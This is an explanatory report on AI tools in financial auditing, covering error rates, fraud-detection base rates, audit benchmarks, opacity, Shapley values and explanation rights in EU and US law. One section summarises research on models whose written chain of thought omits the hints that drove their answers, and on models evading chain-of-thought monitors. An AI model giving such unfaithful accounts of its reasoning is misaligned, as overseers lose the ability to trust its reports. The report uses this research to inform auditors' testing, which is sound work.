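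The calculation gives the chance that something goes wrong, but not how much damage follows. The FRC uses the term "amplification risk" for small errors that grow as other components process them. Suppose the agent tests 200 of the wholesaler's invoices, worth £400,000 in total, and wrongly accepts one fictitious invoice for £2,000. Auditors normally project the errors in a sample onto all the sales. This invoice is 0.5% of the sample by value, so across £400 million in annual sales the projected error would be £2 million, twice the £1 million materiality threshold. Because the agent accepted the invoice, the auditors would not make that projection.

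One component can also misinterpret another's output, which the FRC calls interface risk. If one program writes a delivery date of 12 January as 12/01 and another reads the month first, the second will date the delivery 1 December. A sale that the company recorded too early would then appear to belong in the right year.

In an agent, a language model often plans the work as well, a role the FRC calls the orchestrator. If its plan leaves out the wholesaler's Irish branch, the result will be incomplete even if every later step is correct. The agent can also drift from its original goal. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent may repeatedly compress its instructions. A request to find late deliveries "including those sent directly by suppliers" may then lose the quoted words.

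If a check after each step caught and corrected half of the errors, the chance that all ten steps are correct would rise from 82% to about 90%.

### Checking a million journal entries

A tool that tests every transaction can still leave an auditor very uncertain, because fraudulent entries are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 journal entries, 100 of them fraudulent. The tool catches 95% of the fraudulent entries and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones.

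| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

A flag raises the probability that an entry is fraudulent from one in 10,000 to only about one in 106. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to almost a million genuine entries, so false alarms far outnumber the frauds.

Checking the 10,094 flagged entries at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, most of a working year for one person. A team that finds innocent explanations for the first 100 may want to accept the rest without checking them. But even if 95 of the flagged entries were fraudulent, a team checking them in random order would have a 39% chance of finding no fraud in the first 100.

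The firm could use a second test to shorten the list. If it also catches 95% of frauds and flags 1% of genuine entries, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, both will flag about 190 entries, nearly half of them fraudulent. But the number of missed frauds will roughly double, to about ten. If both tests look for similar patterns, they will tend to flag the same genuine entries, and the list will be longer.

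Each unflagged entry has about a one in 198,000 chance of being fraudulent. The auditor can safely assume that any particular one is genuine, but could have safely assumed this before anyone ran the tool. Taken together, the unflagged entries may still contain a material misstatement. If the five missed frauds average £250,000, they total £1.25 million, which would be material at the wholesaler.

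The figure of five is also an average. Fraudulent entries at one company often come from the same scheme, and a tool may catch every entry from a familiar scheme and none from a new one. At a particular company, the tool could therefore miss no fraudulent entries or 100.

Planting fictitious frauds in a copy of the data is a better way to test what the tool misses than sampling the unflagged entries. A random sample of 300 unflagged entries would have about a 0.15% chance of including any of the five. If the firm plants 59 frauds and the tool catches them all, the firm can be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 5% of frauds of that kind. That confidence does not extend to kinds of fraud that nobody thought to plant.

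Auditors should be wary of a vendor that advertises only accuracy. The tool in this example classifies 99.0% of entries correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would classify 99.99% of them correctly.

The FRC recognises that an AI procedure may cover a whole population and still provide less conclusive information about each item than traditional testing would. An auditor who compares a sale with its delivery note and bank receipt learns much more about that sale than they would from its risk score. The auditor can use the flags to decide which entries to investigate, and can treat the findings of that investigation as evidence. For the unflagged entries, the auditor needs further support, such as tests of the tool on similar data, tests of the company's controls or direct checks of the year-end balances.

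### How well current models do audit work

The FRC traces the five faults to four limitations of language models. It argues that the models reproduce patterns in language without truly understanding meaning, that their learned knowledge comes entirely from their training data, that they can learn only a finite number of patterns, and that they can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Some of these limitations matter less than they did because, as the FRC notes, a model can now look up an accounting standard or use a calculator instead of remembering the rule or doing the sum unaided. An auditor can also leave open whether a model "truly" understands a lease, because test results are more useful for judging its reliability.

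*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, September 2026) contains 90 tasks based on the work of junior auditors. Half involve filling in a workpaper, the spreadsheet in which auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions, and half involve reviewing one. The tasks come from audits of six invented companies, with an average of 179 files each. To make the companies realistic, the researchers used statistics from real audits, adding random noise to protect the clients' confidentiality. Auditors spent over 1,100 hours on development and review.

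The researchers had eleven leading models each fill in the 45 workpapers eight times. A workpaper passed only if it met every applicable criterion on a marking scheme, about ten on average. The best model passed 69% of its attempts and passed all eight attempts on 44% of the tasks.

The model passed 69% of its attempts overall, but its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The published percentages imply that it passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 tasks, and less than half the time on the other 25. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5% of them. A firm that can identify the dependable tasks in advance can let the model do those and keep people on the rest. Looking only at the average would lead a firm to trust the model too little on the dependable tasks and too much on the others.

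The strict marking makes the models look less accurate on individual checks than they are. If a workpaper must pass ten independent checks, a 69% pass rate corresponds to being right on about 96% of individual checks. But the marking covers only selected points, so a workpaper that passes may still contain other errors. The invented companies also have tidier records than many real ones, because the researchers limited common errors and ambiguities in the files. Several of the researchers work for Modus Audit, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers concluded that experts still need to review the models' work. Newer models may well score higher, but they would have to become more consistent as well as better on average before firms could drop that review.

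*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models can spot inconsistent figures in financial statements, and found that false alarms were the main problem. Panda took the accounts of 43 large US companies and created altered versions with one wrong number each. The main comparison used 43 clean sets of statements and 62 altered ones. In nine of the fourteen completed runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the clean statements. A warning from such a model is almost no evidence of an error, because the model also flags nearly all correct statements.

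Much of this seems to come from how the researcher posed the task. The prompt included a checklist of relationships between figures, but the statements did not show every figure needed to interpret them. For instance, if a company paid a dividend, its profit will not match the change in its retained earnings (the profits it has kept), and a model that treats every such gap as an error will flag correct accounts. One run produced no false alarms and caught all the visible errors. When Panda rounded the numbers, as companies do in published accounts, that model's detection rate fell to 79%, missing 13 of the 62 errors. Firms therefore need to test a tool with their own prompts and with documents in the form their auditors will use.

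Fixed-rule software is often better for this kind of checking. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, audit data analytics director at the accounting firm RSM UK, told ICAEW that no generative tool will give exactly the right output every time, and recommended building a more rules-based tool alongside the generative one to analyse data.

Rules are much less help with fraud that leaves the arithmetic intact. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real company filings, restated accounts and enforcement documents from the US securities regulator to test whether models can find the true source of reported performance, recognise misleading explanations and identify the type of misconduct. The researchers found that current models struggle to combine the figures with managers' explanations and the evidence from restatements. They also acknowledge that the tasks do not fully reproduce a real audit, in which an auditor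 can request more evidence and change course. A model that could request the wholesaler's gate log might do better, but only if it recognised that the log was needed.

### The case for a more error-prone tool

The FRC argues that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of deficient output from an AI procedure if the procedure is much more effective when it works and lowers the expected audit risk overall. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts.

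Suppose there is a 10% chance that the wholesaler's revenue contains a material misstatement. A traditional sample would detect 70% of such misstatements, which leaves a 3% chance of an undetected one. An AI test of every sale would detect 95% if its output were sound and none if it were deficient. If the output is deficient in one audit in ten, the tool detects 85.5% overall and leaves a risk of about 1.5%. The tool is the better choice unless its output is deficient in more than 26% of audits.

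The argument is stronger when fraud is rare. A random sample of 300 from the million journal entries has only about a 3% chance of including any of the 100 frauds. An auditor would do better by targeting suspicious entries, but the AI tool would still have to perform very badly to be worse than random sampling.

Good design can also make individual errors less important. In one of the FRC's examples, a firm uses a language model to look for signs of risk in contracts, such as refund clauses and payments that depend on later events. A calculator turns these signs into a score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Suppose a risky contract contains three equally weighted signs and the model finds each one 95% of the time, independently. If the threshold requires all three, the tool selects the contract 86% of the time. If two are enough, it does so more than 99% of the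 time. The lower threshold will also select more harmless contracts, so auditors will have more contracts to test.

In the same example, the firm needs good evidence of the tool's performance because nobody reviews its classification of each contract. Any errors it still makes in testing will probably go uncorrected in use. In the FRC's other example, a model summarises board minutes, but the auditor still reads the minutes, so the firm can accept a less reliable model but saves less time.

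The argument depends on quantities that firms seldom know. The 70%, 95% and 10% in the revenue example are invented, and the FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare quantitatively how persuasive AI and traditional procedures are. A firm that wants to save money will be tempted to choose favourable estimates. Even if the AI procedure is better than the old one, the audit must still reduce the risk to an acceptably low level.

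Average failure rates also don't show how the failures are distributed. In 1,000 audits like the wholesaler's, the sample would leave about 30 material misstatements undetected, and the AI test about 15. People working on different audits will probably make different mistakes, but a single tool might fail at every company that uses a particular accounting program, and each audit team would see the same reassuring result. A firm could reasonably accept the lower average, but it should keep some traditional testing in each industry to detect a shared failure.

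### Comparing AI with human auditors

Human auditors also make mistakes, and US inspections provide some evidence of how often. PCAOB inspectors examine parts of selected audits. Their most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the results for 780 audits by 143 firms.

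| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

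The PCAOB (2026) found deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected, but cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's financial statements are materially misstated. The auditor may have reached the right answer without enough evidence. Inspectors choose audits mainly by risk and pick some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the US profession, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the results may not be representative of a firm's audits overall.

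The Big Four's improvement has aroused suspicion because it is so large. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that it arose by chance alone at one in 14,000. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, but the actual rate was 8%. The US securities regulator had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board, and the article raises the possibility that officials removed findings inspectors had proposed. It acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

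Jha's figures don't fit well with the idea that the Big Four received special treatment, because smaller US firms with much less political influence also improved sharply. The figures could still reflect more lenient inspections in general, although the slight rise among non-US firms in global networks is evidence against that too. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that inspection findings increased in a survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions.

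AI may have contributed to the US improvement, but the inspection rates do not show whether it did. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, the largest fall among the Big Four. Richard Jackson, its chief technology officer for assurance in the Americas, told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its previous rate unacceptable and had been "very focused on improvements". More training, closer review or easier inspections could also have produced this result. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, says the regulator is still working out what caused the improvement.

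Other audits leave much more room for AI to help. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) from the US law firm King & Spalding lists journal entries among the three areas with the most deficiencies in these audits. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms might still be an improvement for a team that hardly tests journal entries.

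The Big Four's 8% deficiency rate is not comparable with the best model's 31% failure rate on workpapers, because inspectors look at finished audits, which managers and partners have already reviewed, while Huang and colleagues marked the models' unreviewed work. Suppose a human reviewer corrects 90% of the failed workpapers, and the failures are independent. About 3% of workpapers would still fail, and about 22% of audits with eight such workpapers would contain at least one failure. Some of those failures would be trivial, so this figure is not comparable with a deficiency rate either, but it means that a firm using today's models would depend heavily on the quality of its reviewers.

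A fair test would give the same company files, with planted errors, to ordinary audit teams, to an AI tool and to teams using the tool. Researchers could then count each group's missed errors and false alarms after normal review. Rapps (2026), in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality*, suggests that the profession's doubts about AI could make the whole audit more transparent. Firms that ran such tests would also learn their human procedures' error rates, which they need to apply the FRC's argument.

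## Opacity: what auditors and affected people need explained

An AI system is opaque when its users, or the people its decisions affect, cannot find out why it gave an output. A firm can still measure how often such a system is wrong. In CCAB's case of the retailer Advanced Widgits, the audit manager could not tell the finance chief why the platform had flagged sales at certain stores. An auditor in that position needs to know how much weight to give the flag. Someone refused a loan needs to know whether the lender had the right facts about her and what would have changed the answer, so an explanation that helps the auditor may be useless to her, and vice versa.

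### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three reasons why people cannot see into an algorithm.

One cause of opacity is secrecy. The vendor or lender knows how the system works but chooses not to explain it, usually to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. A contract or court order can require disclosure.

Opacity can also come from a lack of expertise. A vendor may hand over full documentation that nobody on the audit team can understand. Training or hiring a specialist helps. The FRC expects people who review AI output to be competent to spot its faults. It thinks audit and accounting knowledge may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist.

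The last is complexity. Anyone can follow a model that uses six yes-or-no questions about a borrower. A large language model produces each word through calculations on billions of numbers, and publishing them would not explain why it gave March as a lease's renewal date. Even its developers cannot fully trace how it reached that answer. A lender can often avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, but this option isn't available for reading 300 leases because no simple model can do it.

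The cause of the opacity matters because different causes need different remedies. A team that can't understand what a vendor discloses needs training, but training won't reveal what the vendor withholds. Vendors can also use complexity as an excuse for secrecy. Even when a model really is too complex to explain, its vendor may still know which data it uses, how it was tested and where it did badly, and an auditor can insist on being told.

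### The argument from due care

The duty of due care suggests an argument against using opaque tools at all:

1. An auditor who takes due care relies on a tool only with good reason to trust its output.
2. Having good reason requires understanding the tool's reasoning.
3. Nobody can understand the reasoning of some tools, including large language models.
4. Auditors may therefore not rely on those tools.

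The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third is close to true for now. If the second were also true, EY and KPMG would have to remove most of the agents they are building into their audit platforms.

The FRC accepts that audit firms usually cannot obtain a vendor's training data for a language model, and that they may be unable to evaluate the internal logic of components they buy. In its view, neither gap rules out using the tool, but both may affect how much testing the firm should do. Testing outputs may therefore matter more than it would for other software. A firm can also get assurance about a component from a third party, though it may still want to run its own tests for its intended use.

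This seems right, because people often have good reason to rely on things they cannot explain. A partner relies on a junior auditor whose thoughts she cannot inspect, because she has seen the junior's work. The comparison is limited, because she can ask the junior for reasons and knows from long experience how people go wrong. A junior who has read 300 leases correctly is unlikely to misread the next one because its table has an unusual layout, but an AI tool might. Opacity makes it hard to predict where a tool will do badly, so the FRC recommends testing a wide variety of cases.

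Whether testing is enough depends first on how closely the test cases resemble the work. If a firm tests a tool on 300 leases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar leases is below 1%. But if only 15 of the 300 were handwritten, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate on handwritten leases is below about 18%. A team whose client has mostly handwritten leases would learn very little from this test.

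Testing an AI tool's outputs also requires somebody to know the right answer. This is easy for a renewal date. It is much harder for whether a company can keep trading for another year, because the outcome is known too late and most companies survive whatever the auditor thought. Experts may never agree on the correct value of an unusual patent. Output testing therefore provides much stronger support for using AI to extract facts than for using it to make judgements.

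Managers who learn what a fraud-detection tool overlooks can arrange their transactions to evade it, so the cases it handles in use will be harder than the ones it was tested on. A tool can also pass a test for a bad reason. For example, a model trained on one company's past fraud might learn to flag every entry posted by a particular bookkeeper. It would do very well on more data from that company but be useless anywhere else. Someone who could see how the model reached its results would notice the problem immediately, while a tester would need data from a second company to find it.

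At the other extreme, opacity hardly matters if people check everything the tool produces. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives the example of a language model that helps an auditor research a company's business environment. If the team checks all the outputs against the cited sources, the FRC thinks it may be appropriate to document less about the tool, because the checking makes it less relevant that the team used AI. (Record-keeping is a matter for the later discussion of governance.)

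The argument holds in a narrower form, which is that an auditor should not rely on an opaque tool when neither past tests nor present checks can show that its answer is right. That would rule out relying on a tool's unexplained conclusion that a company can keep trading, but not on its table of lease dates.

### Dividing a score among its causes

When a tool returns a score, software can partly explain it by dividing the score among the inputs that produced it. The most common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among members who contribute unequally.

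Suppose a tool scores journal entries for risk based on two warning signs, a large amount and late posting. An entry with neither sign scores 10, and an entry with both scores 70. The method has to divide the extra 60 points between the two signs. The table compares this tool's scores with those of a second tool.

| Warning signs present | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
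| Large amount only | 30 | 45 |
| Late posting only | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

The method adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. With the first tool, adding the large amount first raises the score from 10 to 30, a gain of 20. Adding it after late posting raises the score from 20 to 70, a gain of 50. The amount gets credit for the average, 35 points. Late posting adds 10 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which averages to 25. The two credits add up to 60, the full rise in the score from 10 to 70.

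The work grows quickly with the number of signs. Twenty signs have over a million possible combinations, so the software often estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut for particular kinds of model.

An auditor who sees "amount 35, lateness 25" knows roughly where to start looking. But if the bookkeeper had posted the entry on time, the score would have been 30, not the 45 you get by subtracting the 25 points for lateness. Half of the 60 extra points arise only when both signs occur together, and the method splits those points equally between them without showing the split.

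The second tool adds the effects of the two signs, and its Shapley values are also 35 and 25. If the auditors investigate every score above 40, they will check every large entry with the second tool, but only large entries that were also posted late with the first. The two tools' explanations for an entry with both signs are identical, so they don't show that the tools would lead the auditors to very different sets of transactions.

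The credits also depend on the starting point, so two different explanations of the same score can both be arithmetically correct. If the software compares the entry with a typical large entry instead of one with no warning signs, the starting score is 30, lateness gets all 40 remaining points and the amount gets none.

Even a complete explanation of the score would not show whether the entry is false, or whether late posting is a good reason for suspicion. Shapley values can be more useful for finding faults in the tool itself. If most of the points on every flagged entry came from the identity of one bookkeeper, the firm would know that something had gone wrong in training.

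### Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its answer

Language models can write out their reasoning, which looks like a far better explanation than two numbers. The FRC suggests building tools that explain their outputs, to reduce the risk that auditors misinterpret them. One way it mentions is to include the chain of thought that led to the output (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer), with references to the information considered.

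The suggestion assumes that this text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. Several groups tested this in 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. The unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

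*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models without hints. It used pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that consistently argued for "yes" to both or "no" to both. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on did so on only 0.04%. The same Claude model did badly in the hint experiment, so faithfulness seems to depend heavily on the situation. The hint experiment is the closer match to an audit, where prompts are full of other people's opinions.

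Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, however, found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's written reasoning is much more revealing when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model that needs 15 written steps to reconcile two ledgers is probably using those steps, but one asked whether unsold sofas have lost value may settle on an answer first and then write reasons to support it.

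All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages will not carry over to current ones. A firm can run the same kind of experiment on its own tool. It could ask the tool about 50 stock write-downs, once with last year's audit memo attached and once without. If the memo changed 20 of the conclusions and the tool mentioned it in only five of those explanations, the other 15 would leave out something that decided the answer. Vendors often show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original, which is another reason to test what the firm's auditors will see.

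Unfaithful reasoning, meaning stated reasoning that did not produce the tool's answer, is not always a problem. If a tool's explanation assigns a sale to January because the delivery note is dated 2 January, the auditor can check the note and judge the argument on its merits. Faithfulness matters when the auditor wants to skip that check because the reasoning sounds careful, or to predict how the tool will treat the next sale.

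For that reason, the references the FRC suggests are more useful than the chain of thought. In its example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the software first divides the minutes into numbered segments, and the model must cite a segment for everything it puts in the summary. The FRC expects this to reduce fabrication as well as help the reviewer. A reviewer can follow each reference without knowing how the model works, but the references don't show what the summary has left out.

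### When the company's own figures come from a model

Auditors can stop using an opaque tool of their own, but they cannot simply set aside an opaque model that belongs to the company they are auditing. Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how much customers will fail to pay or what a lawsuit will cost. *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that AI is now used in these estimates and judgements.

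In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main US accountancy body, published a practice aid called *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*. Its first section covers companies' use of AI. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the AICPA advises auditors to find out early in the engagement how far the company relies on AI in its financial reporting. This includes indirect reliance through other parts of the business. At the wholesaler, a model that the sales team uses to set customers' credit limits affects how many of them fail to pay, even if the finance department does not know about the model.

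The aid explains how AI differs from ordinary automation and how this may change the auditor's assessment of risk. An ordinary program that calculates depreciation applies the same formula every time, so a few recalculations can show that it works. A learned model may treat two similar debts differently, and retraining can change its answers from one quarter to the next. The AICPA lists data risks, model risks, hallucinations, explainability and bias as considerations. According to *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026), the aid also covers how the accuracy, completeness, diversity, quality, relevance and volume of the data affect a system's reliability. Under the aid, auditors should also consider whether the team has the skills for the job.

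The most difficult tasks for auditors are judging the risk of misstatement and weighing their evidence at companies that use AI. According to Bacudo, the AICPA will later add fuller advice on both. For now, older standards largely govern AI in US audits, as CalCPA, the California accountants' society, points out.

Those older standards are useful here because they give auditors three ways to test an estimate, alone or in combination: examining how the company made it, making an independent estimate, or looking at what happened after the year-end. The last two do not require understanding the company's model.

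Suppose customers owe the wholesaler £50 million, and its model predicts that £1.5 million of this will never arrive. The auditor makes a rough estimate from past losses:

| Age of debt | Amount owed | Past loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | £40 million | 1% | £0.4 million |
| Up to 90 days late | £7 million | 10% | £0.7 million |
| More than 90 days late | £3 million | 50% | £1.5 million |
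| Total | £50 million | | £2.6 million |

The £1.1 million gap exceeds the £1 million materiality threshold, but it does not prove the model wrong. The model may account for something that a table of ages leaves out, such as a hospital group that always pays, but late. The auditor can check the bank statements. If customers have paid £2 million of the oldest debts by March, the rough estimate falls to £1.6 million and the model's figure looks reasonable. If they have paid nothing, the managers need to justify the figure with more than the fact that the model calculated it.

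Auditors cannot use bank statements to check an estimate of a claim that an insurer will settle in 2045. For such estimates, they have to examine the model and how the company controls it. Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data* lists questions that managers should be ready to answer, including how the company decided that AI suited the purpose, how it monitors performance, how often it back-tests the model (compares old predictions with what later happened), how much human oversight there is and how people override the output.

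Back-testing provides limited evidence that a model is reliable. A model that predicted customer defaults well from 2022 to 2025 has been tested only under those four years' conditions, however many customers it scored, and may fail in a recession. Managers' overrides can be more revealing. If managers overrode the model 40 times and 36 of those changes reduced the expected loss, the auditor should suspect that they wanted a higher profit. The auditor should also ask for the versions of the model that the company rejected, because managers who try five versions and adopt the one with the lowest expected losses can bias the accounts without changing any output.

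An opaque model can also be a problem when its figure is right. The auditors of larger listed US companies must give an opinion on the company's internal controls as well as on its accounts. If nobody at the wholesaler could have noticed an error by the model, the wholesaler's controls would be weak even in a year when customers paid exactly as predicted.

Auditors face a further obstacle when the company bought the model and the vendor will not discuss it. A SOC 1 report, in which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls over services that affect its customers' accounts, can partly help. Bacudo notes that the AICPA has issued guidance on how a supplier's use of AI may affect these reports. If a material figure comes from the model and the auditor can neither test the model nor support the figure in some other way, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give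 one. Companies therefore have a strong reason to ask vendors for access before they buy.

### What people refused a loan or a job are owed in Europe

Auditors can demand documents and ultimately refuse to sign the audit report, but a rejected applicant has to rely on the law. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The examples in its preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. People subject to them can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

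The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) settled who must give that information. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

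The Court treated the score itself as the decision, relying on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either company. The agency would have owed her none because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

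The ruling depends on how lenders use a score, not on who formally signs the refusal. That is sensible, but it leaves room for dispute over how closely a lender must follow the score for the ruling to apply. A bank that departs from the score in 2% of cases surely still draws strongly on it, but one that departs from it in 30% of cases may not. The second bank's customers could then lose the right to an explanation, even though the score still decided most of their applications.

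*SCHUFA* left open how much the company has to explain. In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The company later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal.

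An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. To let her check the answer, the company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

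The lender from the first section rejects anyone whose chance of default it estimates at above about 9%. It might tell an applicant that its estimate for her was 12%, and that it would have been 8% without a missed card payment in March. She can then have the record corrected if the missed payment was someone else's, and she knows what to avoid if it was hers. This explanation is more useful to her in practice than the formula, or than a list of Shapley values that omits the 9% limit.

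Several such statements may be true at once. Perhaps the estimate would also have been 8% if she had lived two streets away, and the lender would rather mention the card payment. The Court's standard offers some protection, because she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. Because the standard also refers to what was "actually applied", a lender that asked a language model to write a plausible reason for each refusal would not be complying, however clear the letters were, unless that reason had driven the decision.

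Enforcement is the weak point. The Austrian court's ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself became final in 2019, but the parties were still disputing what it had to disclose when the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice press release, states that the court does not decide the dispute itself. The case therefore returned to Vienna. Few people would persist for so long over €10 a month. Neither judgment binds UK courts, though they may take both into account.

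### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, without waiting for a court case. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, so lenders cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

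The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has applied the rule to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it told lenders that they must give reasons even when they use "black-box" models. FedFin, a financial policy consultancy, noted that the CFPB did this without public notice or comment. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not tick a reason from the checklist on its sample forms if that reason does not accurately identify why they refused the applicant.

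The CFPB reports that it rescinded or withdrew a number of rules and guidance documents in 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes: the removal of the "effects test" for discrimination, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. The first matters for bias, but none of the three removes the requirement to give reasons.

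An accurate US notice can still be less useful than the European kind. Suppose a lender's model produced the first tool's scores from the table above, with high debts in place of the large amount and a short credit history in place of late posting, and the lender refused anyone above 40. An applicant with both problems scores 70. The notice would list both reasons, and she might conclude that she had to fix both, when fixing either would bring her below 40. Knowing this would help her a great deal, because she can pay off debts faster than she can build a credit history.

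Job applicants in the US are entitled to much less explanation. An employer must give an applicant a copy of an outside agency's background report before rejecting them because of it, but federal law gives no general right to reasons when an employer ranks CVs with its own software. The European right would help a rejected applicant with a wrong date on her CV far more, provided that no person had a real part in the decision.

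### The trade-secret objection

Companies object that explanations reveal trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but not that they can justify telling people nothing. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

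The objection is weak against the kind of explanation the Court suggested. An applicant who is told that a missed payment raised her estimated risk from 8% to 12% learns about only one point in a large model. A competitor could collect thousands of these answers and begin to reconstruct the scoring, but this would be slow and expensive, and regular retraining would make the results out of date. The objection is stronger against disclosing the full formula and a year of other people's scores, as the Vienna expert wanted.

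The risk that people will game a model is a better reason for withholding details, though not in every case. A borrower who pays off a credit card because she learns that it will improve her score has probably become a safer borrower. If she learns that the model gives higher scores to people who apply in the morning, she can raise her score without becoming safer, but the lender should probably drop that factor anyway. The case for withholding details is stronger in fraud detection, because someone who learns exactly which invoices a tool flags can forge the next ones to avoid it. An insurer can reasonably tell a claimant which facts in the claim it disputes without disclosing every pattern its software looks for.

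## Relying on AI too much or too little, and the loss of skill

An explanation of an AI tool's output is of little use to an auditor who would have accepted the output anyway. Auditors can misjudge a tool by accepting output that is wrong or dismissing output that is right. Their ethical code requires them to judge how much reliance is reasonable, but in experiments this judgement varies with factors unrelated to the quality of the evidence, such as auditors' confidence in their own computer skills.

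### Over-reliance and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over better evidence that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error.

People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. Suppose a tool reports that the furniture wholesaler delivered a £300,000 order in December. A gate log in the auditor's file shows that the lorry left on 3 January, but the auditor trusts the tool and leaves the sale in the wrong year.

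People make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* describes a 2025 test in which Microsoft's Copilot left revenue recognition off its list of risk areas for a wholesaler's audit, although the auditing standard ISA 240 presumes a significant risk of fraud there. Newer models may well include it, but an auditor who planned the audit from such a list would do too little work on revenue.

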